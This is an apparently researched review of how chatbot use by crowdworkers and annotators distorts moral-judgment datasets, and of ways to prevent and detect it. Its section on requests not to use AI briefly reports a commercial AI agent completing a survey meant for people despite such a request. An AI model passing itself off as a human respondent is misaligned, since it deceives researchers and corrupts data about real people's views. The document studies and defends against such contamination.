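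Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared model text with human answers from three studies with high-quality samples. The studies had finished before ChatGPT's release, so the answers were certainly human. The models' answers were consistently more neutral and abstract than the human ones, and more alike. The human answers were more emotional and contained more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The comparison estimates what would happen if model text fully replaced human answers. The effect on a real dataset would be smaller, because a worker may take only a phrase or an idea from a chatbot.

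Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in work that people actually submitted. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they repeated their summarization task on Prolific and measured how similar the summaries were to one another. Summaries that their classifier labeled as model-written scored 45.6% for similarity, and the rest scored 27.1%. Part of that gap may come from the method, since a classifier that looks for ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that resemble each other. Signs of model use can sometimes be found without a classifier, as when Rilla and colleagues found identical nonsensical answers from several participants who had passed all the researchers' other checks.

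The sameness extends to the arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, against 3.4% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for sensible hygiene without neurotic sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Others pointed out that hygiene standards differ between cultures, or discussed religious purification rituals.

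The newspaper presumably wanted different opinions when it invited its writers, so a random group of crowdworkers would repeat one another more than those writers did. But even when the researchers explicitly asked the models for varied answers, a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. So a worker who asks a chatbot for something original is still likely to miss the rarer views.

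Chatbot use also varies between groups of workers. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, people who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they used AI for writing. If two groups had the same mean rating of −1.35 for releasing rightfully convicted prisoners, but 10% of one group and 30% of the other submitted GPT-4o-mini's rating instead of their own, their recorded means would be −0.83 and 0.20. A researcher comparing the groups would wrongly conclude that their moral views differ by about one point.

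### What disappears from moral data

Chatbot use reduces the share of minority verdicts in proportion to how many answers come from the chatbot. If one person in ten thinks an act is fine and the chatbot never gives that answer, getting 20% of answers from the chatbot reduces the minority share from 10% to 8%. The loss is modest when chatbot use is spread evenly, but it can be much larger when only a few workers represent a viewpoint. About eight of the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101 had spent less than ten years in the United States, so if two of them had relied on a chatbot, a quarter of that group would have contributed little of their own judgment.

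Chatbot-written answers are more likely to lose minority reasons than minority verdicts, because people reach the same verdict for many different reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied Scruples, and had models judge the same dilemmas and explain their judgments. They sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common made up 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% of mentions by people. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The gap was widest on dilemmas where people disagreed.

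The forum's readers responded to the original posts, while the models saw versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in more abstract terms to hide their source. The missing details may explain some of the models' narrowness, but the difference is probably too large for them to explain all of it. The comparison is still the best evidence on homogenisation that comes directly from moral judgments.

Hostile reasons also go missing. Someone training a polite assistant may be glad to lose them, but she could delete hostile answers herself. A researcher who wants to know how many people condemn an act out of contempt for the person doing it can't recover answers that workers never wrote. Xu gives the example of a workplace survey on diversity in which employees let a chatbot phrase their answers. Everyone could seem to have only nice things to say, and managers could conclude that discrimination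 isn't a problem.

Chatbots produce a lot of text that resembles ambivalence. Kim and colleagues found that, in debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. A person who writes that a dinner guest was rude but that she would have done the same is describing a real conflict. A chatbot's balanced paragraph about respecting both the host's effort and the guest's autonomy looks much the same in a dataset, so researchers have trouble interpreting even the human ambivalence.

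This hedging can coexist with the ratings above, where GPT-4o-mini was more extreme than the average person. A model may rate an act it treats as clearly good near the end of the scale and still write cautiously about a disputed question. A contaminated corpus could therefore combine overconfident ratings with noncommittal rationales.

Chatbot-written answers may leave out local norms, because models lean towards the customs that dominate their training text. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States. AI writing suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles and changed both what they wrote about and how they wrote. The experiment tested writing on cultural topics rather than moral judgment, but a rationale such as "guests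 where I grew up take at least one bite" depends on the same kind of detail, which is easily lost when a chatbot suggests a more general sentence about appreciating the host's effort.

### Whether an assisted answer is still the worker's own

Assisted answers are often better written, and the worker may agree with every word. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier attributed to models kept 40.1% of the essential keywords from the original abstracts, compared with 31.2% for the others. The result was similar when they identified chatbot use in other ways. The most common reason workers gave Zhang, Xu and Alvero for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. A worker with a clear moral opinion but poor written English may represent herself better with a chatbot. Similarly, Xu is less worried about people who use a model to sharpen an opinion they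 already hold than about people who borrow its account of what others think.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Prolific workers to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all. Their essays resembled those of the group without access, and they felt as strongly that the writing was in their own voice.

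The rest had the model write much of the essay. Their essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral on the question than essays by the group without access to it. These people chose to rely on the model, so some may have had weaker opinions to begin with, and the experiment can't separate that from the model's influence. They said the essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everybody else was with theirs. So a worker's willingness to submit an answer is poor evidence that it expresses her view.

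Even help with wording can change the content. Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. A worker who skims the corrected version of her rationale could easily miss such a change.

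A moral rationale should also be judged by whether it records what the annotator thinks, not by how well it is written. A clumsy, unfair or half-finished reason may be an accurate record, and replacing it with a better argument then makes the data worse.

How much of this counts as contamination depends on what the dataset is meant to record. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* raises the possibility that AI help will become part of how people normally answer questions, and Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker is synthetic. Assisted answers could be the right data for a study of how people form moral opinions now that a chatbot is always at hand. Most moral norm corpora, however, are meant to record the judgments that people bring with them. They can include a worker's own verdict that a chatbot translated, but not a verdict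 that the chatbot supplied. A rationale polished by a chatbot falls in between, because the verdict may be sound but the rationale is no longer reliable evidence of what the worker thought.

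## Preventing and detecting chatbot use by annotators

A project that wants workers' own judgments can discourage chatbot use, or look for signs of it and discard the affected answers. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot answers in their data, 41 had expected them. About three-quarters of those 41 had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks (questions planted to catch people who aren't reading). All of them found chatbot answers anyway, but it would take an experiment to show how many more there would have been without the precautions.

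### Requests and obstacles

Veselovsky and colleagues ran the largest test of ways to prevent chatbot use in July 2023, as part of their summarization study on Prolific. They first gave 161 workers the task without mentioning AI and estimated that 33 to 35% of them used a model. Three weeks later they randomly split 720 workers among nine versions of the task, which combined three sets of instructions with three page designs. The instructions either said nothing about AI, asked for a summary "in your own words", or told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI because the team would be monitoring for it. The page either worked normally, showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text, or blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the team's classifier-based estimate of the share of workers who used a model in each version.

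| | Normal page | Abstract as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut the rate by about 42%, which the team describes as nearly half. Each version had only about 80 workers, so averages across versions are more reliable than the result for any single one. On average, the direct request lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points, the image by 8 and blocked pasting by 7. The indirect request lowered it by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

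These effects are no larger than the ordinary variation between batches. With the same instructions and a normal page, the estimated rate was about 35% in the first batch and 28% in the second. Researchers who add an obstacle halfway through data collection therefore can't tell from a falling rate whether the obstacle worked. They would have to assign workers to the two page designs at random, as in this experiment.

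Directly asking workers not to use AI reduced their self-reported use much more than the classifier's estimate. On the normal page, the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Workers were probably less willing to admit something they had been told not to do, although the team had promised that admitting it wouldn't affect their pay. Stricter rules may therefore lead workers to underreport chatbot use.

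Workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords in their summaries, perhaps because they hesitated to reuse phrases from the abstract. This problem probably wouldn't arise with moral rationales, which have no source text to preserve. None of the measures made the summaries significantly more varied. Removing some of the chatbot answers would change the average similarity only a little, so the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference.

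Xu and Malkin tested a request not to use AI on an opinion survey, which is closer to moral annotation. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 Americans, split into five groups, how they felt about drones collecting data on them. On Prolific, 8% of the 50 participants who took the ordinary version showed signs of chatbot use. Another 50 read that the researchers needed the "real opinions of real people" and had to agree to answer without AI, and none of them showed such signs. The difference was four people and wasn't statistically significant. A version twice as long also produced fewer suspected cases (2%), so the 8% could easily have been high by chance.

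Requests not to use AI may do more to stop autonomous agents. In early 2026, the same researchers had three commercial agents try the survey. When it asked for answers without AI, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in seven of 30. Gemini had also refused the version without this request, because the consent form showed that the survey was meant for people.

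Asking workers not to use chatbots is less effective if nothing happens to those who do. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which a worker used ChatGPT despite instructions prohibiting AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid all 60 workers. Some respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey recommended fair pay instead, but in Sehgal and colleagues' data, better-paid studies had slightly more chatbot use after controlling for task length and other factors. There may be other good reasons to pay more, but better pay doesn't seem to be enough to prevent chatbot use.

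### What happens when workers can't paste

Xu and Malkin found signs of chatbot use in 83.7% of participants in the ordinary version of their Mechanical Turk study. They blocked copying and pasting for another 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% of them still used a chatbot. They also classed 29.4% of this group's responses as low quality, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. They concluded that blocking pasting may reduce chatbot use without improving the data, since workers who want to finish quickly can give careless answers instead.

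One recommendation is to leave pasting enabled. The choice is less clear for a moral corpus, because a researcher can easily spot and delete a careless answer such as "traffic jam", while a fluent chatbot paragraph about respecting the host's effort may stay in the data permanently. On a rating scale, however, a careless click looks like any other answer. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best clues for detecting chatbot use. Rilla and colleagues avoided this problem in a Prolific study by blocking pasting but still recording who tried it, which 4.7% of participants did.

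Screen readers used by blind workers can't read an image of the text unless the researcher supplies a text version.

### Paste and keystroke logs

A logging script can record typing, copying, pasting and switching tabs, but the rule for deciding which behavior is suspicious matters a great deal. In Xu and Malkin's study, 30.7% of participants who could paste copied or pasted something, often for innocent reasons. The researchers suspected participants who had both copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who had pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. This flagged 46 of 199 participants, or 23%. The rules matched the researchers' own reading of the responses, but the researchers had written the rules after reading those same responses, and nobody knew for certain which answers came from chatbots.

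Veselovsky and colleagues compared their log with a classifier that hadn't used it. The classifier labeled 55% of summaries as model-written when the worker had pasted something and 9% when the worker hadn't. So pasting is a useful clue, but discarding every summary that involved pasting would have removed many that people probably wrote themselves.

Tab switches and completion times are weaker evidence of chatbot use. Xu and Malkin found that counting tab switches produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. Completion time is no better, although researchers commonly rely on it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, people who admitted using a model finished 21.9% faster than the others. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users took about four minutes longer on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

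Comprehension questions give equally mixed results. On Xu and Malkin's question, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, however, people with suspicious typing records outperformed the rest, possibly because some workers use a chatbot only for open questions and click through the others. Performance on comprehension questions is therefore weak evidence of whether someone used a chatbot.

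### Classifiers, human readers and self-reports

A classifier doesn't need a log, but its training data must include examples that people certainly wrote. A project that collects moral rules or stories could use Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, which date from 2020. A ten-word rule gives a classifier little evidence, so it would probably have to judge all of a worker's rules together.

General-purpose detectors need no training but are harder to check. Veselovsky and colleagues ran GPTZero on the summaries from their first Prolific batch, and it labeled 28.5% as model-written, while their own classifier labeled 33.3%. In the second batch, the two disagreed on roughly one summary in seven. Two tools can thus give similar estimates of the contamination rate while flagging different workers. Researchers who only want to estimate the rate can tolerate these disagreements and correct the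 count for detector errors, but those who want to delete individual answers can't.

Having people read the responses is a reasonable second check. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study rated how likely each response was to have come from a chatbot, with fairly good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.72). The paste rules or a self-report had also flagged 80% of the participants the researchers suspected. But the researchers knew what to look for, and the participants made little effort to hide chatbot use.

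Workers also underreport chatbot use when researchers ask about the task they have just finished. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, 31 workers either finished implausibly fast or pasted text with traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using AI. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using it, including the few whose pasting looked suspicious. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said they had used AI, though some of them may have been clicking at random. The two commercial agents that completed surveys disclosed AI use more often than people did, in 61 of 63 cases.

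### Checks supplied by the platform

Prolific offers its own "authenticity checks". *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), an article on the company's website, says the version for open questions looks at more than 15 behaviors, including pasting and tab switching. Prolific says that in testing, 98.7% of the answers the check flagged came from AI (its precision) and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of human answers. The article doesn't give the share of AI answers that the check catches.

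If the detector catches every chatbot-written answer and wrongly flags 0.6% of human answers, 94% of its flags would be correct in a study where chatbots wrote 9% of the answers. If they wrote 1%, as in Sehgal and colleagues' estimate, only 63% would be correct. Under these assumptions, the claimed 98.7% is possible only if AI wrote nearly a third of the test answers or more, so researchers shouldn't expect it in an ordinary Prolific study.

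This check doesn't cover ratings and multiple-choice answers, although workers use chatbots for those too. A newer Prolific check covers every question type, but it looks for autonomous agents, which seem rare on the platform so far. It made no errors in Gordon's test, but the test included only 125 people, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%. It also isn't designed to detect a person who reads a dilemma, asks a chatbot in another window and selects the chatbot's answer.

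Using several checks together catches more cases but also flags more genuine annotators. In Gordon's comparison, a set of visual illusions caught every agent but also failed 29% of the humans. Rilla and colleagues used two automated bot checks in a single study, and only two of the 16 people who failed one also did badly on the other. Discarding everyone who fails any check could remove many genuine annotators, while discarding only those who fail every check would remove almost nobody.

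### Costs to workers

Keystroke logging is a form of surveillance. According to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*, the researchers who ran the 2023 Mechanical Turk study acknowledged that secretly logging keystrokes was ethically questionable and unsuitable for larger-scale use. Xu and Malkin disclosed in their consent form that the page would record what participants typed and where they clicked. Telling workers about the monitoring may also deter some chatbot use, so there is little reason to keep it secret.

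Logs can also record more than detection requires. A full keystroke log includes text a worker typed and then deleted, which in a moral survey could be an admission about her own conduct. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only patterns of input, such as typing versus pasting, and never sensitive content. A script could follow this advice by storing the length of each paste and whether it matched text on the page, but not the pasted text.

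A falsely accused worker can lose much more than one payment. Platforms record how many of a worker's submissions researchers have rejected, and researchers use that record to decide who may take part. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two mistaken rejections in 100 submissions would have excluded someone. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowdworkers against misinformation, reports that workers said they might avoid multi-session studies for fear that a late rejection would damage their record. It recommends explaining in advance exactly what leads to rejection.

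Researchers often punish workers on weak evidence. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot answers, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, though most had relied on clues such as writing style and speed. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of their suspicions. Paying everyone is the better default, because it takes much less evidence to decide that an answer is too doubtful for a dataset than to decide that its writer cheated. It does remove a deterrent, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, but a project can pay for a suspect answer, leave it out and not invite the worker back, which still makes repeated chatbot use less profitable.

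Checks are also likely to flag people who use a chatbot for translation or grammar. A worker who writes her reason in Polish and pastes in an English translation leaves the same trace as one who pastes in a chatbot's opinion. Xu and Malkin didn't try to separate the two, because a researcher usually can't tell them apart. Discarding both would remove some of the people whose moral views an English-language corpus already underrepresents. It would also tend to remove workers from other groups that use AI for writing more than average, such as the Black and Republican workers in the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero.

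Researchers disagree about whether to let crowdworkers use a language model to correct their writing. Of the 120 people who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use, 22 approved of editing and grammar correction, while 14 said that crowdworkers should never use a language model. A project that collects moral judgments can avoid much of this conflict by letting workers write their rationales in the language they think in and then translating them itself. If it allows grammar help, it should also ask for the worker's original draft, since a model's corrections can change the meaning.

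### Choosing measures by answer format

The right combination of measures for moral annotation depends mainly on what workers submit. These suggestions assume that the project wants unaided judgments and recruits on Prolific or a platform of similar quality. On Mechanical Turk, so many answers are suspect that no combination of these measures is likely to make a dataset usable.

| Format | To discourage chatbot use | To detect it |
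|---|---|---|
| Rating or choice | A direct request, and short items that are quicker to judge than to paste | Log copying of the item's text; compare workers across many items |
| One-sentence rationale | A direct request, with permission to write in any language | Log pasting; read each worker's rationales together |
| Several rules of thumb | The same, and fewer rules per situation | Log pasting; look for similar rules from different workers |
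| Story or dilemma | A small group of known writers, with some supervised sessions | Log pasting; train a classifier on stories written before ChatGPT |

When workers give ratings, the only trace of chatbot use may be that they copied the dilemma's text. This weak clue justifies at most a closer look at the worker. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across studies, since a few heavy users account for most chatbot use. For moral ratings, that evidence shouldn't include agreement with the majority, because that can reward chatbot use.

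Projects that collect both a rating and a rationale should ask for the rating first, before the worker has a reason to open a chatbot. A suspicious rationale then doesn't automatically discredit the rating. Sehgal and colleagues found that 40% of assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests many workers get help with a particular answer and do the rest themselves.

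Careful hiring helps most with stories, because a few dozen writers can produce a whole corpus. Some researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues already prefer a small in-house group whose work they check regularly. The drawback is that fewer people decide which situations the corpus contains.

Discarding answers also changes the reference labels. If three of five annotators call an act bad and two call it OK, removing one suspicious "bad" leaves a tie. Unless the project recruits a replacement, the item may drop out, and the corpus will lose contested cases. Velutharambath and colleagues advise publishing the exclusion rules and comparing the results before and after filtering. For a moral corpus, the most useful comparison is a count of the items whose majority verdict changes. Releasing the flagged answers, labeled as such, would let later users repeat the comparison with a better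 detector.

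## How a model's suggested label changes an annotator's moral judgment

Some projects deliberately show annotators a model's answer. In this workflow, called pre-annotation, a model labels every item and a person accepts or replaces each label. Checking a label should be quicker than producing one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, describe annotation that once took weeks and now takes days. The labels also look trustworthy because a person has seen every item.

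But an annotator who starts with an empty form has to choose among all the labels, while one who reviews a suggested label has no reason to consider the others if she finds it acceptable. In the example of the guest who refuses a friend's dish, three of five annotators chose "bad" and two chose "OK". Someone who would have chosen "OK" might see "bad" suggested, find it defensible and accept it. A supervisor would see no mistake, but the dataset would no longer contain her own judgment.

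### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on the judgment a person then gives. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, long before anyone worried about chatbots. When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure the pull as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (suggested − initial)

Suppose an annotator rates how wrong the guest's refusal was, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). She first thinks 3, the model suggests 6, and she settles on 4. Her weight on advice is (4 − 3) / (6 − 3), or 0.33, so she moved a third of the way to the model's rating. A weight of 0 means she ignored the suggestion, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The formula is undefined if the model's suggestion matches her first rating, because the denominator is then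 zero.

If every annotator gives the model's suggested rating the same weight *w*, the average rating moves by *w* times the gap between the model's rating and the human average. The average moves just as far when a share *c* = *w* of workers secretly submit the model's rating. But anchoring on the suggestion pulls everyone toward the same point, so the standard deviation shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its old value. For the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, a weight of 0.2 on GPT-4o-mini's rating would move the average from −1.35 to −0.32, exactly as 20% contamination did. Contamination raised the standard deviation from 2.93 to 3.34, whereas uniform anchoring would lower it to 2.34 and make a contested issue look more settled than it is.

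Annotators won't all give the suggested label the same weight. An average weight of 0.2 could mean that everyone moved a little toward the suggestion or that one person in five copied it, and only the individual answers can show which.

Annotators can't move partway between labels such as "wrong" and "fine", so the equivalent measure is the share who switch to the model's label. If 60% of annotators would choose the model's label unaided and 75% choose it after seeing it, then 15 of every 40 who would have disagreed switched, a rate of 37.5%.

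Both measures depend on knowing the judgment the annotator would have made alone, which ordinary pre-annotation does not record. Experiments address this by comparing people who saw suggestions with people who didn't.

### What happened when workers saw suggested labels

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators from Prolific made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from small group conversations held in New York in 2022 about vaccines and community support during the pandemic. For each quote, annotators selected every theme that applied from a list of 20 written by community workers, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

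One group saw only the quotes. A second group also saw a line of "suggested tags" from OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw a form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted. The researchers then repeated the plain-text version with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and again with GPT-4 on 200 quotes from a Boston conversation series, with 41 possible labels.

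The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, and 91 seconds with Llama's. In the Boston data, the average was 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful each set of suggestions was, which may explain the extra time.

In the New York experiments, all the assisted groups reported significantly more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. But they did no better on planted questions with clear answers, which about 12% of annotators failed overall. Earlier annotators had nearly all agreed on these easy questions, so the questions could only rule out a serious loss of attention.

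The labels themselves changed a great deal. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose a label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggested tags, so telling people the tags came from AI made little difference. Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the form highlighted the tags.

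These shifts would change a researcher's conclusions about the community. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in only four of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's tags found it in 19 quotes, which tied it for second place.

GPT-4 also appeared to become much better at the task. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people chose after seeing its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

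A suggested label may remind an annotator of a theme that applies, since she can easily overlook one when there are 20 to consider. The experiment can't separate useful reminders from anchoring, because there is no independent answer to check the labels against. For moral data, reminders are more likely to help when annotators choose reasons from a list, such as the ten principles that Machidon and colleagues offered. They are much less likely to help with ratings, because annotators are unlikely to overlook an option such as "OK" on a five-step scale.

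Experts seem to be influenced by a model's labels too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to label paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labeled one transcript alone and another while seeing GPT-4's labels. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. Excluding one expert whose work was interrupted, their reading speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute.

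Only four experts took part, and they differed widely. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, even though that expert worked almost four times faster with the suggestions. The transcripts also differed, which may explain some of this variation.

In an earlier stage, the same experts came up with the topics. The two who saw GPT-4's list mostly merged or removed its topics and ended with 12, while the two who worked without it ended with 27. When all four combined their lists, they kept five topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance, which they defended firmly although few passages mentioned it. A project that lets a model propose the moral principles annotators choose from could lose rare concerns in the same way, before anyone labels an item.

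### When annotators correct the model

A 2021 German study by Beck, Lee and colleagues, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, is more encouraging. The team had 21 social science students label tweets about pandemic measures as unrelated, neutral comment, support or opposition. Seven students got no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 tweets labeled by experts, and seven saw suggestions from a version that kept learning from each student's own answers.

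The students rejected many of the suggestions. In the group with the fixed model, they changed 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated", including one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. They also changed 101 "support" labels to "neutral" or "unrelated", and 88 "comment" labels to "support" or "opposition". They accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't grow more trusting. On 60 tweets with known expert labels, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for students working alone.

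That accuracy figure is weak evidence that students resist bad suggestions. The 60 tweets came from the model's training set, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them, so students could score well simply by accepting the suggestions. A steady acceptance rate doesn't rule out anchoring either, since students may have relied on the model from the first tweet.

The final labels are weak evidence that the students accepted some of the model's errors. The model's most common error on unrelated tweets was to label them comments, and the students who saw its suggestions used "comment" for 41.5% of their new tweets, compared with 34.6% among those who worked alone. Each group had only seven students, so personal habits could account for the difference. Still, the students could have corrected many of the model's errors and accepted others.

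People seem more likely to correct a suggestion when it is visibly wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 annotators check emissions figures that the researchers had planted errors in and presented as an AI's readings of company tables. Annotators caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labeling rules. Calling the refused dish "bad" is less obviously a mistake than labeling Naomi Campbell's suit government policy, because most people who would have said "OK" can see why someone might say "bad".

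### Evidence from moral judgments

Two to three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested how a chatbot influences moral verdicts (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They used two sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five. In the "switch" dilemma, one can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the "bridge" dilemma, one can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger in front of it. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

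ChatGPT gave answers both for and against the sacrifice when the researchers asked much the same question in different words. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one before asking for a judgment, the same order as in pre-annotation. Half the versions attributed the answer to ChatGPT and half to an unnamed moral advisor.

Participants followed the advice in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it changed the majority's judgment. Telling them the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made also differed depending on which advice they had read, so they had apparently adopted the chatbot's position as their own.

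Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but, as planned in advance, analyzed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who paid less attention were probably less affected. The experiment had no group without advice, so it shows that opposite advice produced different judgments, but not how much either kind of advice changed people's judgments from those they would have made without it.

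*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared people in Japan who received advice with people who did not. Of the 111 people without advice, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 22.5% in the bridge dilemma. Advice changed answers to the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect on the bridge dilemma. People may hold on to judgments that rest on a strong emotion, such as horror at pushing someone to his death, but Krügel and colleagues found a large effect on the bridge dilemma. With only about a hundred people per group, Ikeda could have missed a moderate effect. Ikeda also surveyed the people without advice about three weeks before the others.

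Adding a reason makes a suggestion more persuasive. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment at the Russian bank Sberbank, based on Solomon Asch's studies in which people tended to go along with a group that was plainly wrong. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, some on a video call with six actors who gave scripted answers, and others after hearing an "AI" that was really a set of recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against prevailing moral norms. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the human group scored 1.12, an AI that gave one or two sentences of reasoning scored 1.23, and an AI that gave only its answer scored 1.56. Participants had to answer aloud, which probably creates more pressure than a web form does.

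The closest study of this in real moral annotation is *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025). Nine people, mostly researchers, reviewed labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o had given to 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Each label named a moral foundation, one of six broad concerns such as care or fairness, and the people or things that the tweet praised or blamed. Reviewers approved the label or entered their own.

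Reviewers approved 90.8% of GPT-4o's labels when they saw its explanations and 64.8% when they didn't. Islam and Goldwasser call these figures the model's accuracy, but approval also depends on how persuasive the explanation is, and nobody labeled the tweets unaided for comparison. It's also unclear whether GPT-4o's labels were the same with and without explanations. If they were, the explanations alone led reviewers to accept another 26% of them.

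Krippendorff's alpha among the reviewers was 0.979, which is almost perfect agreement. Eight of the nine said the task would be hard or very hard without the labels and explanations, so agreement was probably this high in large part because they all started from the same answer. The reviewers did catch some errors, such as GPT-4o finding a moral appeal to authority in "Pentagon to require COVID vaccine for all troops by Sept. 15", which only reports a fact.

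The direction in which a suggested label shifts an annotator's judgment depends on the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* presents evidence that ChatGPT's advice on the switch and bridge dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. If a project changes its model halfway through, differences between the early and late labels could come from the new model's suggestions rather than from the annotators' own judgments.

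### How voting magnifies a small pull

Most corpora combine several answers into a reference label, and one might hope that a vote would cancel out the influence on individuals. It does the opposite, because everyone is pulled in the same direction. If each of five annotators independently matches the model's label with probability *p*, the chance that at least three do so is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

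If five annotators judge independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing a particular label, the majority chooses it 68.3% of the time. If a model's suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 75%, the majority chooses it 89.6% of the time. A suggestion that moves individual annotators by 15 percentage points therefore raises the chance of a majority for that label by about 21.

The table applies the same switching rate, 37.5% of those who would have disagreed, to items with different levels of initial human agreement with the model. Its last column uses the four-of-five rule from ETHICS.

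| Chance that one annotator matches the model, unaided → assisted | Majority matches the model | At least 4 of 5 match the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 62.5% | 32% → 72% | 9% → 38% |
| 60% → 75% | 68% → 90% | 34% → 63% |
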